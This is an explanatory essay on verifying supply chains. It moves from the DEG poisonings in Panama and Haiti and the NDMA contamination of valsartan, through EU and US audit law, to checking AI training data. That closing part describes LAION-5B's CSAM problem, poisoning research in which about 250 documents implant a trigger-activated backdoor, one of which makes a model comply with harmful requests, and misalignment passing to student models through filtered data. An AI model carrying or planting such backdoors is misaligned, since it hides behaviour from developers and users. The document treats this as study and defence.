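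The factory had no licence to make drug ingredients. It called its product "TD glycerin", and a former salesman said TD stood for *tidai*, the Chinese word for "substitute". Its certificate of analysis gave the purity as 99.5%. Nobody has disclosed whether the factory ran the test behind that figure. When Chinese officials later tested a batch, they found DEG and two other substances but no glycerin.

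In 2003 CNSC Fortune Way, a state-owned trader in Beijing, bought the syrup. It translated the certificate into English and replaced the factory's name with its own. Rasfer International, a trader in Barcelona, received the barrels that September, copied Fortune Way's figures and added its own logo. Rasfer's manager said that Fortune Way had never told Rasfer who made the syrup. Rasfer sold the barrels to Medicom, a Panamanian broker, and said that Medicom never asked who the maker was. Medicom kept the barrels for more than two years. Panamanian officials said it improperly changed the expiry date before the government used the syrup.

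None of the three traders tested the glycerin, and the government laboratory did not detect the poison either. The purity figure stayed on the certificate each time it was rewritten, but the name of the factory, the only firm that could vouch for the figure, was lost. A buyer who had that name could have found out, as the reporters did, that the factory had no licence to make drug ingredients.

The traders had an ordinary commercial reason to remove the manufacturer's name. A customer who knows the manufacturer can buy from it directly next time, and Rasfer's margin was already small. It paid $9,900 for the barrels and sold them for $11,322.

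Doctors in Panama City noticed the illness in September 2006. The patients first appeared to have Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that causes weakness and paralysis. Doctors later suspected a blood-pressure drug that about half of the early patients had received, but tests found nothing wrong with it. The drug can cause a cough, and a patient who had taken cough syrup for this side effect helped lead the doctors to the syrup. The CDC found diethylene glycol (DEG) in the syrup the day after investigators flew the bottles to the United States.

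The number of deaths is uncertain because families had buried many victims before anyone knew the cause, and DEG is hard to find in a decomposed body. According to CBS News, a Panamanian prosecutor said that tests showed at least 94 people had died and that he was investigating 293 more deaths. *Counterfeit Drug Aftermath Still Plagues Panama*, from the Partnership for Safe Medicines, gives a later count of 116 confirmed deaths.

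Chinese officials put most of the blame on the Panamanian importer. According to The Tico Times' *China blames Panamanian importer for poison medicine* (2007), a deputy minister said the syrup was two years past its shelf life, and that emails showed Rasfer knew "TD glycerin" was not authorised for medicines in China. Rasfer replied that Medicom had asked for the cheapest pure glycerin and that Fortune Way had certified the product as 99.5% pure. If the minister described the emails correctly, they count against Rasfer. The expiry date matters much less, because DEG is just as poisonous when fresh. The FDA answered that nobody would have died if the barrels had held 99.5% glycerin. China closed the factory in July 2007 (Ang, 2007, *China Closes Firms Over Tainted Products*).

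Forged documents had led to deaths in China earlier in 2006. Wang Guiping, a former tailor turned chemical trader, forged his licences and laboratory reports and sold industrial syrup to a drug maker, Qiqihar No. 2 Pharmaceutical. He had tested the syrup by swallowing some, but he then switched to DEG without tasting it. DEG cost 6,000 to 7,000 yuan a ton, compared with 15,000 for pharmaceutical-grade syrup. At least 18 patients died after taking one of the resulting medicines. Wang and the Taixing factory had bought their DEG from the same manufacturer.

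### Before and after Panama

Ten years before Panama, DEG had reached Haiti in much the same way. Children there took fever syrup made with Chinese "glycerin" that had passed through six hands. FDA puts the deaths at 80 or more. Bogdanich and Hooker give at least 88, counting only children whom doctors remembered or whose hospital records survived. The traders had removed the original source from the documents and barrels, a practice one of them called "neutralization". FDA needed about a year and a half to get an investigator into the suspected factory, which by then had stopped making glycerin and had no records for him to inspect.

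Experts met in Washington in 1997 and recommended certificates that would let a buyer trace a product through every intermediary to its manufacturer. The World Health Organization (WHO) gave similar advice in 1998. The traders in the Panama case rewrote their certificates in 2003.

*Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) reports that 82 children in The Gambia developed acute kidney injury between June and September 2022, and that 66 of them died. Medicines the children had taken contained DEG and ethylene glycol, a related poison. In October 2022 Indonesian authorities found both in propylene glycol, another solvent for liquid medicines, and Reuters reported an inquiry into 150 deaths. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023)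 cites a WHO count of more than 300 deaths in at least seven countries during this wave, mostly of children under five. In October 2025, after children in India had died, WHO issued another alert about contaminated syrups made there.

FDA found that the outbreaks from the 1990s to Panama followed the same pattern, in which the medicine makers relied on the supplier's certificate and did not run full identity tests on the glycerin. The certificate was often a copy on a distributor's letterhead, which did not make clear who had manufactured the contents. The 2022 outbreak resembled the earlier ones. In one case, the label and certificate for a shipment of propylene glycol suggested that the container might hold something else.

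### Whether a cheap test would have prevented the deaths

Panama is the clearest case of a known test that nobody used. After the Haitian deaths, chemists developed a more accurate and cheaper test for DEG, and CDC's quick result suggests the poison in the syrup was not hard to find.

A buyer that relies on a trader to test a product also relies on the trader to report bad results. In the Haiti case, Vos, the Dutch company that sold the 72 barrels, tested the syrup, found it impure and alerted nobody in Haiti. The Dutch authorities fined Vos $250,000.

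The official American standard for glycerin includes an infrared test, which shows that a sample contains glycerin but is not suitable for detecting DEG mixed into it. A manufacturer that ran only this test could therefore accept diluted glycerin in good faith. Gas chromatography does detect DEG. The analyst vaporises the sample and sends it through a long, narrow tube, from which different substances emerge at different times. Each appears on a chart as a peak whose size shows how much is present.

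One sample may not be enough either. FDA has seen DEG levels vary widely between containers, and Indonesian police reported the same for nine drums. FDA therefore recommends in its 2023 guidance that every container of every lot be sampled, which in Panama would have meant 46 samples instead of one or two. This costs more, but the cost is still small compared with the harm.

Covington's *FDA Implements Guidance on Testing of High-Risk Drug Components for Diethylene Glycol* (2023) explains that the guidance replaced one from 2007 that covered only glycerin, and that FDA put it into effect immediately, without first asking for public comment. The new guidance also covers propylene glycol and other ingredients with a history of contamination. For several of them, including glycerin, the DEG test is part of the official identity test, so US manufacturers must by law run it on samples from each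 shipment of each lot. The limit is 0.10%. FDA also advises distributors and repackers to test, and to issue certificates that name the original manufacturer. Pharmacies that mix medicines themselves may instead rely on a reliable supplier's tests, if they make sure the testing was done properly.

### How valsartan acquired a carcinogen

The Chinese company Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical made the active ingredient valsartan for many sellers of the finished drug. In November 2011 it approved a new process with a different solvent, to increase yield and lower costs, according to FDA's warning letter to the company, *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical MARCS-CMS 566685* (2018).

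Valsartan contains a ring of four nitrogen atoms and one carbon atom. Manufacturers build the ring with an azide, a reactive nitrogen compound, and must then remove any leftover azide. The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains how this removal step contaminated the drug. Manufacturers destroyed the azide with sodium nitrite, in acid or with heat, while the solvent dimethylformamide was still in the mixture. Dimethylformamide can react with water to form dimethylamine, which then combines with nitrite to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA). Regulators class NDMA as a probable human carcinogen based on animal studies.

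The solvent and the nitrite each had a legitimate purpose, but using them together was dangerous. To predict the danger, a chemist had to consider what the solvent might break down into and what those products might react with later in the process. FDA found that Huahai had not considered this when it approved the change. Huahai had also not asked whether the new process needed new test methods.

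The specification for valsartan had no test for NDMA, so a batch could contain it and still pass. On 6 June 2018 a customer complained to Huahai about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents, and the peak turned out to be NDMA. Huahai notified its customers, and European regulators learned of those notices on 25 June, according to O'Donnell (2019) in *Incident Management*.

Huahai's own charts had contained similar evidence for years. The company told FDA's inspectors that it had known of a peak in the region where NDMA was likely to appear, but had taken it for noise. Charts from batches it made in 2012 to validate the new process also had at least one unidentified peak there. The Q7 guideline recommends comparing new batches with a record of the usual impurities. This is meant to catch such changes, but it works only if someone investigates unfamiliar peaks.

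Huahai blamed a single process for the NDMA in its valsartan. FDA then found NDMA in batches made by another process that did not use the suspect solvent, and faulted the company for not considering recovered solvents, shared production lines and batch blending. When Huahai argued that other manufacturers had also found NDMA in their valsartan, FDA replied that the levels in Huahai's product were significantly higher.

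### Inspected, but not for this

*FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) reported that FDA had sent Huahai lists of inspection findings in November 2016 and May 2017. The 2017 findings included a failure to properly investigate unidentified impurities. FDA later said that those findings concerned tests that would not normally have detected nitrosamines, the chemical family that includes NDMA.

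FDA was not entirely consistent about what Huahai should have known. Its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and its drug-centre head, Janet Woodcock, said that "neither regulators nor industry fully understood" how NDMA could form in this process, according to RAPS. But in the warning letter, FDA rejected Huahai's argument that predicting NDMA went beyond current industry practice, and replied that common practice does not always meet legal requirements.

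Both positions have some merit. European regulators had not previously recognised nitrosamines as a possible impurity in this class of drugs. But the European drug industry federation, EFPIA, pointed out that other manufacturers had already identified and controlled nitrosamine risks in their own processes. A careful chemist could probably have foreseen the reaction, and Huahai, which designed the process, was best placed to look for it.

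Gottlieb also said he doubted that FDA had been unaware of the process change, according to BioPharma Dive. If he was right, notifying the regulator was not enough, because nobody who knew of the change worked out what the new chemistry would produce.

### The size of the risk

FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of valsartan (320 mg) from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one additional case of cancer over their lifetimes. It chose four years because its tests and the manufacturers' records suggested that the impurities might have been in finished drugs for that long. Many patients took lower doses, and FDA later stressed that the real risk was probably much lower than its estimate.

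A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. In FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*, the worst tablets contained about 20 micrograms of NDMA, roughly 210 times the 0.096 micrograms a day that the agency considers reasonably safe. Regulators set such limits so that a lifetime of daily exposure causes no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people. If the risk rises in proportion to the total dose, taking one of the worst tablets every day for four years of a seventy-year life would cause about 12 extra cancers per 100,000 people (210 × 4/70), or about one in 8,300. The levels varied widely between companies. Some tablets from Teva and Torrent contained more than 10 micrograms, while tablets from the three Hetero Labs lots tested contained 0.33 to 0.44.

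European regulators calculated a higher worst case of 29.5 extra cancers per 100,000 people, or about one in 3,400 (Spinei, 2019, *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*). They assumed six years of exposure to NDMA plus four years of exposure to a second nitrosamine. Both estimates are theoretical and small beside the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer, which the European regulators put at one in two.

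### What the European regulators concluded

In June 2020 the European regulators published a report on the lessons of the case, with 40 recommendations (summarised in Unger 2020, *Nitrosamine Impurities In Medicines*). They identified two main causes, badly designed processes and manufacturers' poor knowledge of how their own ingredient had been developed. Their inspectors had not routinely judged whether a manufacturer's development studies were adequate, and had not told the licensing authorities about shortcomings in them. So an inspector could check that a plant followed its process without asking whether the process was chemically sound.

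The company that sells the finished drug is legally responsible for its quality, but the regulators acknowledged in their report that the company may know too little about how the ingredient is made to judge the risk. Some sellers could not readily tell which of their batches contained Huahai's valsartan. The regulators recommended better audits of ingredient makers, clearer rules on supplier qualification, records that trace each lot through the supply chain, and penalties for companies that fail to ensure quality.

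Industry comments in the European Medicines Agency's *Overview of comments received on recommendations in report on lessons learnt* (2020) show why better audits are hard to get. In Europe, an ingredient maker can submit confidential details of its process to the authorities without giving them all to its customers. AESGP, a trade association for makers of non-prescription medicines, said that the medicine's seller then has to be able to rely fully on the supplier. It added that some ingredient makers limit auditors' time and access to documents, charge fees of, for example, £5,000, or turn away customers that buy too little. EFPIA wanted regulators to require ingredient makers to give their customers more information.

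By April 2025 the European regulators had dealt with most of the recommendations. They had also asked every company selling medicines in the EU to assess its products for nitrosamines and test those at risk. FDA had closed its warning letter to Huahai by November 2021, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021).

### A false certificate and an unassessed change

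In Panama the certificate was false, and each trader passed on its figures without checking them. Every buyer in the chain could have asked for the manufacturer's original certificate and tested the syrup for DEG, without understanding how the factory worked or needing its cooperation.

Those checks would not have helped a buyer of Huahai's valsartan. The manufacturer's name was on the product, the drums did contain valsartan, and the certificate could be accurate for every test it listed. FDA accused Huahai of poor investigation, not forgery, which suggests the supplier was honest but careless. Someone who knew the details of the new process had to assess what else it might produce before the first batch shipped. Huahai had those details but did not make that assessment, and many of its customers could not make it themselves. They could still ask about any peak they did not recognise, which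 is how the NDMA was discovered.

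## What drug law lets a manufacturer delegate

Under both European and American law, a drug manufacturer that cannot judge a supplier's chemistry itself, or has nobody to send to a plant abroad, may hire someone else to do the checking. The manufacturer stays responsible for the result, and many of the detailed rules concern what it must do with an auditor's report.

### Hiring an auditor in the EU

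Any company that makes medicines in the European Union, or imports them from outside, needs a manufacturing authorisation. Article 46 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) sets out the holder's duties. Since a 2011 amendment aimed at falsified medicines, point (f) has required the holder to audit the sites of the companies that make and distribute its active ingredients. The holder may do this itself or through a contractor, but "without prejudice to his responsibility as provided for in this Directive", so if the contractor overlooks something, the manufacturer is still responsible for having used the ingredient.

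The duty to audit does not cover excipients, the other ingredients of a medicine, such as solvents and sweeteners. The manufacturer must instead make a formal risk assessment that considers the excipient's source, its intended use and any earlier quality defects. The glycerin in Panama's cold medicine was an excipient, so a European company buying the same barrels would have had no automatic duty to visit the factory. It would still have had to verify that the glycerin was authentic, and its risk assessment should have rated glycerin among the riskiest excipients because of the long record of DEG poisonings.

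The EU is replacing the directive. The new legislation takes effect on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). In *EU Pharma Package* (2026), the law firm Sidley expected a 24-month transition for many provisions, so the old rules will matter for some time. The Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), a compromise text from February 2026, calls for "regular" audits and still allows contractors to do them, but leaves out the phrase about responsibility. The omission probably changes little, because the manufacturer still has the duty to verify and the contractor still acts on its behalf.

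*Guidance on good manufacturing practice and good distribution practice*, a set of questions and answers from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), explains how EU inspectors interpret the current duty. A manufacturer may use a regulator's GMP certificate to decide which suppliers to audit first, but not as a replacement for its own audit. A bad result from a regulator has a stronger effect. *QP Declaration*, a trade article on EMA's replies to industry comments, reports that manufacturers should not buy from a site that an EU authority has found non-compliant. This difference makes sense because a serious failure at a plant affects every customer, while a pass may be weak evidence about one customer's product.

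EMA's inspectors also accept "paper-based audits", in which the auditor reviews documents without visiting, but only as a temporary measure between site visits. Further up the chain, a manufacturer may rely on its ingredient maker's audits of the suppliers of intermediates (partly finished forms of the ingredient) if a contract provides for this. The manufacturer must still document the whole chain back to the makers of the starting materials, and occasionally trace a delivered batch back through it. With heparin, such a trace would probably have stopped at the consolidators.

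### The Qualified Person's declaration

In the EU, a named professional called the Qualified Person must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer can release it. The Qualified Person also signs a declaration that the active ingredient was made to GMP. This declaration goes to the authorities with applications to sell a medicine, and Part C lists the audits that support it.

EMA's *Questions and answers on how should third party audit(s) be reflected* (2025) explains how to fill in Part C when someone else did the audit. The declaration must name the company that visited the plant, even if it belongs to the same corporate group as the manufacturer. The manufacturer must have hired the auditor itself. Agents who only arranged the visit do not belong in the table. The same rules apply when several manufacturers share a report, so each needs a contract with the auditor.

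The signature is meant to follow a real assessment. The Qualified Person must ensure that someone has checked the contract, the auditors' competence, the scope and length of the visit, and the supplier's plans for correcting any faults, and has recorded the conclusion. EMA expects the audit report to give the auditors' names and employers, the dates and number of days on site, the buildings and production stages they examined, and any area they could not enter. The report should also list what the audit did not cover. The high-risk subjects that auditors should consider include the potential for unknown impurities, which was Huahai's problem, and the control of changes. The Qualified Person must not release the medicine without knowing that the auditors recommended the site.

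Inspectors can demand the full report, including the supplier's replies. The manufacturer must therefore buy the full report, not just a certificate or a summary, and has a reason to read it carefully.

EMA gives several examples of conflicts of interest. An auditor may have family or financial ties to the supplier, or may once have worked there and be shown documents he or she wrote. A contractor may earn a bonus if the supplier passes. An audit company may profit from selling the same report to several manufacturers, which is the business model of some commercial providers. EMA requires auditors to declare these conflicts and the Qualified Person to consider how they might have affected the audit, but it does not ban them. If a conflict emerges later, the Qualified Person may have to reassess a report the manufacturer has already relied on.

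Declarations work best for ties that an auditor can easily recognise, such as a former job. They are less useful against a general reluctance to upset a supplier whose cooperation the audit company will need again next year.

### Quality agreements and the American rule

American law covers audits in less detail. Section 711 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act, which Congress passed in 2012, added a sentence to the drug statute's definition of GMP. *Section 711 of FDASIA and Regulatory Obligations*, a blog post, quotes the sentence in full. GMP now "includes the implementation of oversight and controls over the manufacture of drugs", including control of the risks from raw materials and finished products. FDA describes the section as a clarification, which implies that companies already had this duty.

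Section 711 does not mention audits or contractors. An American manufacturer therefore has more freedom than a European one to choose how it oversees a supplier, but less to cite in its defense if the method fails. Under the statute, a drug made without following GMP counts as adulterated even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, so FDA can act on poor supplier oversight before anyone finds a contaminant.

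FDA's 2016 guidance on contract manufacturing covers how a drug's owner divides work with the outside companies that make, pack or test it. The agency recommends a written quality agreement that is separate from the commercial contract, or easy to detach from it, so that the companies can show it to inspectors without revealing their prices. The agreement should state who approves materials, who runs which tests, who investigates failures and which changes the contractor must report. The contractor can do nearly all the physical work, including the laboratory tests. But the owner's quality unit makes the final decision to approve or reject the product, and neither company can use the agreement to delegate its legal duties. FDA can hold both companies responsible for the same failure.

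The European rules are more specific about who must sign with whom. EMA expects a direct written contract between the company that holds the licence to sell the medicine and the manufacturer whose Qualified Person certifies each batch. That manufacturer should also have a direct contract with each site that makes, tests, imports or stores the batch before certification. A single contract among all the parties is also acceptable if it spells out what each does.

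In exceptional cases EMA allows a "chain of contracts", in which the certifying manufacturer has a contract with a company that has a contract with the site. This is the arrangement that most resembles the trade in Panama's glycerin, where each firm knew only its neighbours. To prevent that, the certifying manufacturer must:

- have access to every contract in the chain,
- assess the arrangement and accept it in writing,
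- approve any change to a contract before it takes effect,
- make sure that every party has been audited,
- employ enough qualified people to judge the records that come back.

The last condition limits how far a company can shrink its own staff. A manufacturer that outsources all its production still needs employees who would notice if a contractor's record made no sense. EMA holds the manufacturer equally responsible however many firms are involved.

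### Shared audits

A popular ingredient maker may have dozens of customers, each with a duty to audit it. Shared audits let them rely on a single visit. Rx-360, a nonprofit consortium that drug makers and suppliers founded in 2009, organises joint audits in which several members split the cost of an outside auditor. It also makes finished reports available to other companies if the supplier agrees. Commercial providers run similar schemes, and some sell reports from a library.

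EMA clearly accepts a joint audit if the manufacturers sign the contract with the auditor before the visit and can show that the audit's scope fits the ingredients they all buy. It is less clear whether EMA accepts a report that a manufacturer buys afterwards. EMA refers to reports obtained through third parties and makes the manufacturer responsible for their validity and impartiality, but a manufacturer that buys a report after the audit had no say in what the auditors examined. Signing beforehand is therefore safer. It also distinguishes joint audits from SOC 2 reports, which software companies commission from accountants on their own security controls and give to customers.

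A shared report also goes out of date. According to *QP Declaration*, EMA thinks audits of an active-ingredient maker should be no more than three years apart, with exceptions allowed only case by case. The interval runs from the visit, so a company that buys a two-year-old report has about a year before the next audit is due. Even a recent report can describe a plant that has since changed, as happened with the Wyeth audit that Baxter relied on.

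The best argument for sharing audits is that it can make them better. Ten customers who each planned to send one auditor for one day, as Baxter did, could together send two auditors for five days, as FDA did. Sharing also helps the small buyers whom some ingredient makers turn away. The supplier spends less time escorting visitors, and buyers can use the savings to audit suppliers to whom they would otherwise have sent only a questionnaire.

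The main practical objection is that an accurate audit report for one customer may leave out what matters to another. The audit may cover one ingredient, made in one building by one process, while the second customer buys a different ingredient from the same site, made in equipment that several products share. This is why EMA asks for the buildings and stages by name, and why someone at each company has to compare them with what the company buys.

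Critics also worry that a mistake in a shared audit will affect every buyer. Suppose, for illustration, that any audit has a 30% chance of missing a particular fault. If five customers audit separately and their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2% (0.3 to the fifth power), compared with 30% if they share one audit.

But separate audits protect the group only if the customer who finds the fault tells the others or gets the supplier to correct it. Otherwise each customer still has a 30% chance of being misled, as with the shared report, and on average 1.5 of the five are misled under either arrangement. With a shared report, either all five are misled or none are, which is worse when the customers together supply most of a market and a simultaneous recall would leave patients without a drug. Separate audits are also less independent than the calculation assumes,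 because the auditors have similar training, follow the same guideline and see what the supplier has prepared for visitors.

A sensible compromise would be for buyers to share the general inspection of the plant but keep some checks separate, such as testing their own deliveries and asking about the process for their own ingredients. An auditor's error would then be less likely to go undetected.

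### Regulators that rely on each other's inspections

Regulators also have too many plants to inspect and too few inspectors. The EU has mutual recognition agreements on inspections with countries including Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Each side can use the other's inspection results instead of inspecting the same plant itself.

This reliance depends on regular checks of the inspectors. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) includes support for continuing audits of the partner countries' authorities, and a programme that audits the EU's national inspectorates. Few buyers of a shared audit report know as much about the company that wrote it as these regulators know about each other's inspectors.

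The Council of the European Union's compromise text requires authorities conducting a joint inspection within the EU to agree on scope, roles and a leader beforehand, and to commit to accepting the result. One authority may also ask another to take over an inspection entirely, and the other must answer within ten days. Manufacturers cannot make the same commitment about an audit, because each has to judge the report for its own product.

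Countries that export active ingredients to the EU generally have to confirm in writing that each plant works to equivalent standards and that their inspectors visit it repeatedly, sometimes unannounced. They must also report bad findings to the EU without delay. The European manufacturer still has its own duty to audit the plant.

In the United States, section 710 of the 2012 act made it easier for foreign regulators to share information with FDA. FDA can now keep that information confidential if the other government supplied it voluntarily on that condition and a written agreement covers it. But FDA still has to act on the warnings it receives, which it did not do with the foreign findings on heparin firms in 2008.

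### Software and AI in drug factories

Drug makers also buy software that controls equipment, stores test results and helps decide whether a batch is good. Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guide covers these computerised systems. In the version that has applied since 2011, the manufacturer uses a risk assessment to decide whether to audit a software supplier, and must show inspectors, on request, what it learned about the supplier.

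The EU released a much longer draft of Annex 11 for comment in July 2025, together with a new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence. Under the draft Annex 11, a drug maker that relies on a vendor's own testing or on a cloud company's operation of the system remains fully responsible. Depending on the risk, it should audit the vendor or assess it thoroughly before deciding how much of the vendor's work it can use without repeating it. It must also be able to obtain the vendor's documents and explain them to an inspector.

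Annex 22 applies to AI models used in making medicines, such as one that checks images of vials for defects. According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, it covers the model's intended use, the quality of its training data, the handling of test data, and monitoring once the model is in use. Under the draft, the drug maker should review the documentation of training and testing whether it built the model or bought it. The draft also calls for test data that the developers did not use in training. Otherwise a model could pass by learning the answers, much as OSCS passed tests that its makers could read in advance.

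The documentation requirement would be hard to meet for a general-purpose language model whose training process is undisclosed. The draft largely avoids this problem by keeping such models out of critical tasks. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations*, from an industry conference in April, that many commenters objected and wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a type of technology. EMA planned a workshop in June to consider whether that approach could work for generative AI.

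Neither annex appears to have been adopted yet. The consultation on Annex 11 closed on 7 October 2025, according to the Irish medicines regulator, HPRA (2026), and by April 2026 the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but not yet reviewed them in detail. EMA's inspectors aimed to send final texts of both annexes to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. In November the trade site Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a draft. If the EU adopts the annexes largely in their present form, they will bind drug makers that use AI. They would affect AI developers mainly through requests for audits from the drug makers they supply.

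## Training data that passes inspection

An AI developer can check training data on arrival, much as a drug maker tests each delivery. People read part of the data, programs check the rest, and the developer discards whatever fails. Data is in one way easier to inspect than drug ingredients, because people can read a text or look at a picture but can't identify a powder by eye. Inspection can still miss harmful data, because harmful items can be extremely rare in a large dataset and some data does harm that nobody can see by reading it.

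### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The nonprofit LAION compiled the list from Common Crawl and stored no images (LAION, 2023), so users downloaded them from the links. LAION ran its own filters for illegal material before publishing the list.

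Those filters let child sexual abuse images through. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study, compared hashes of the images with hashes of known abuse images. It used both exact hashes, which change if a single pixel changes, and perceptual hashes, which tolerate small edits. Thiel also searched for pictures resembling known ones and ran classifiers, programs trained to recognise a type of image. These methods found many hundreds of known abuse images, and new candidates that outside organisations then verified. Thiel reported 1,008 links, about one in every 5.8 million in the dataset.

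404 Media reported that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, helped pay for LAION-5B. Google has confirmed using LAION data for the first version of its image generator, Imagen, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). It is unclear what checks either company ran on the data. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". Messages on LAION's public chat server show that its leaders had known this could happen.

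LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and posted a notice on its website urging users to delete or clean their copies, whereas a drug supplier would have had to notify each customer. Thiel also wanted hosting sites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, Fortune (2023) reported. Runway, which had worked on the model with Stability AI, didn't remove version 1.5 from Hugging Face until more than eight months after LAION withdrew the dataset, around the time the cleaned version appeared.

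LAION (2024) described how it made the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION could check for matches without opening any link because it had hashed every image in the dataset in early 2023, to detect whether someone had replaced the picture behind a link. It removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and thinks that most of the others were already dead. It also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and that had suspicious words in their captions. Because the deletions include so many harmless entries, nobody can find the illegal links by comparing the old list with the new one.

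LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web obtain such hash lists. It called 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images, but that limit covers only images the organisations knew about by July 2024. Thiel had found images that were not on any list. Hash matching therefore detects only known images, just as the laboratory test for DEG in glycerin is decisive for DEG but cannot detect other contaminants.

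The clean-up depended on provenance, the record of where a component came from and what was done to it. LAION's hashes recorded which picture each link had pointed to. Developers who had built smaller datasets from LAION-5B could clean them by comparing their entries with the new list, if they had kept the links.

### Poison in very small doses

In data poisoning, attackers place material in the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. Nobody had put the abuse images into LAION-5B for that purpose. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, is present, so ordinary tests of the model are unlikely to reveal it.

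*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether larger models are safer from poisoning. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that an attacker would need more of it to poison a large model, because large models train on more text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens, the fragments into which a model splits text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure.

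The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest dataset. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success rate.

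Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. More complicated behaviour may also need more examples. For these reasons, the figure of 250 may not hold for a finished commercial model. More importantly, the number of examples needed barely grew with the size of the dataset, so a developer can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. A percentage limit, like the 0.10% allowed for DEG in glycerin, would offer little protection for the same reason.

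### The odds of finding 250 documents

Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in documents of 1,000 tokens each. The dataset then has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If an inspector draws one million at random, each poisoned document has a 1 in 260 chance of being drawn. The chance that the sample misses all 250 is (1 − 1/260)^250, or about 38%, so the chance that it includes at least one is about 62%. A sample of 10,000 documents has only about a 1% chance of including a poisoned one, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 3.1 million.

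An inspector who spent a minute on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than eight years to read a million documents. The inspector must also recognise the poisoned ones. Gibberish would stand out, but other kinds of poison can look like ordinary text. If the inspector recognises half of the poisoned documents, the chance of finding at least one in the million falls from 62% to about 38%.

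A program can read every document, just as FDA advises testing every container of glycerin. This removes the sampling problem but introduces false alarms. If the program wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will produce 260,000 false alarms and at most 250 correct ones. The developer can discard everything flagged, losing some good data, but a person who wants to know whether an attack has taken place would have to search through the flagged documents.

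The odds were very different with heparin, where 20 of the 28 samples that FDA took at the Changzhou plant contained the contaminant. An inspector who picked three of them at random would have had less than a 2% chance of getting only clean ones, so even a small sample would almost always have been enough. Buyers missed the contaminant because it could pass the tests they used. An inspector of pretraining data has to both find the poison and recognise it.

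Provenance records can improve these odds. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one website that supplied 10,000 documents. An inspector with a reason to suspect that site could read 1,000 of them and expect to see about 25 poisoned ones. But this works only if the attacker used few sources and the developer recorded them. A source's good reputation also doesn't guarantee that its documents are safe. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

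### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud's team instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what remained. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

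A fondness for owls is harmless, but the researchers saw the same effect with misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. Students became misaligned when trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Number sequences are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They had a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that mentioned the animal or scored 0.95 or less out of 1. They then compared students trained on the remaining paraphrases with students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points, for eagles by 11, and for wolves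 and elephants by 2 to 3. The change for owls was too uncertain to count as an effect.

The effect persisted even when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins rose by 18 points. Anyone reading those paraphrases would have expected the opposite effect, if any. The study covers only animal preferences in one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and no human checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. Still, it is good evidence that a developer cannot rule out this kind of transfer by reading the data.

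### How much a shared base model matters

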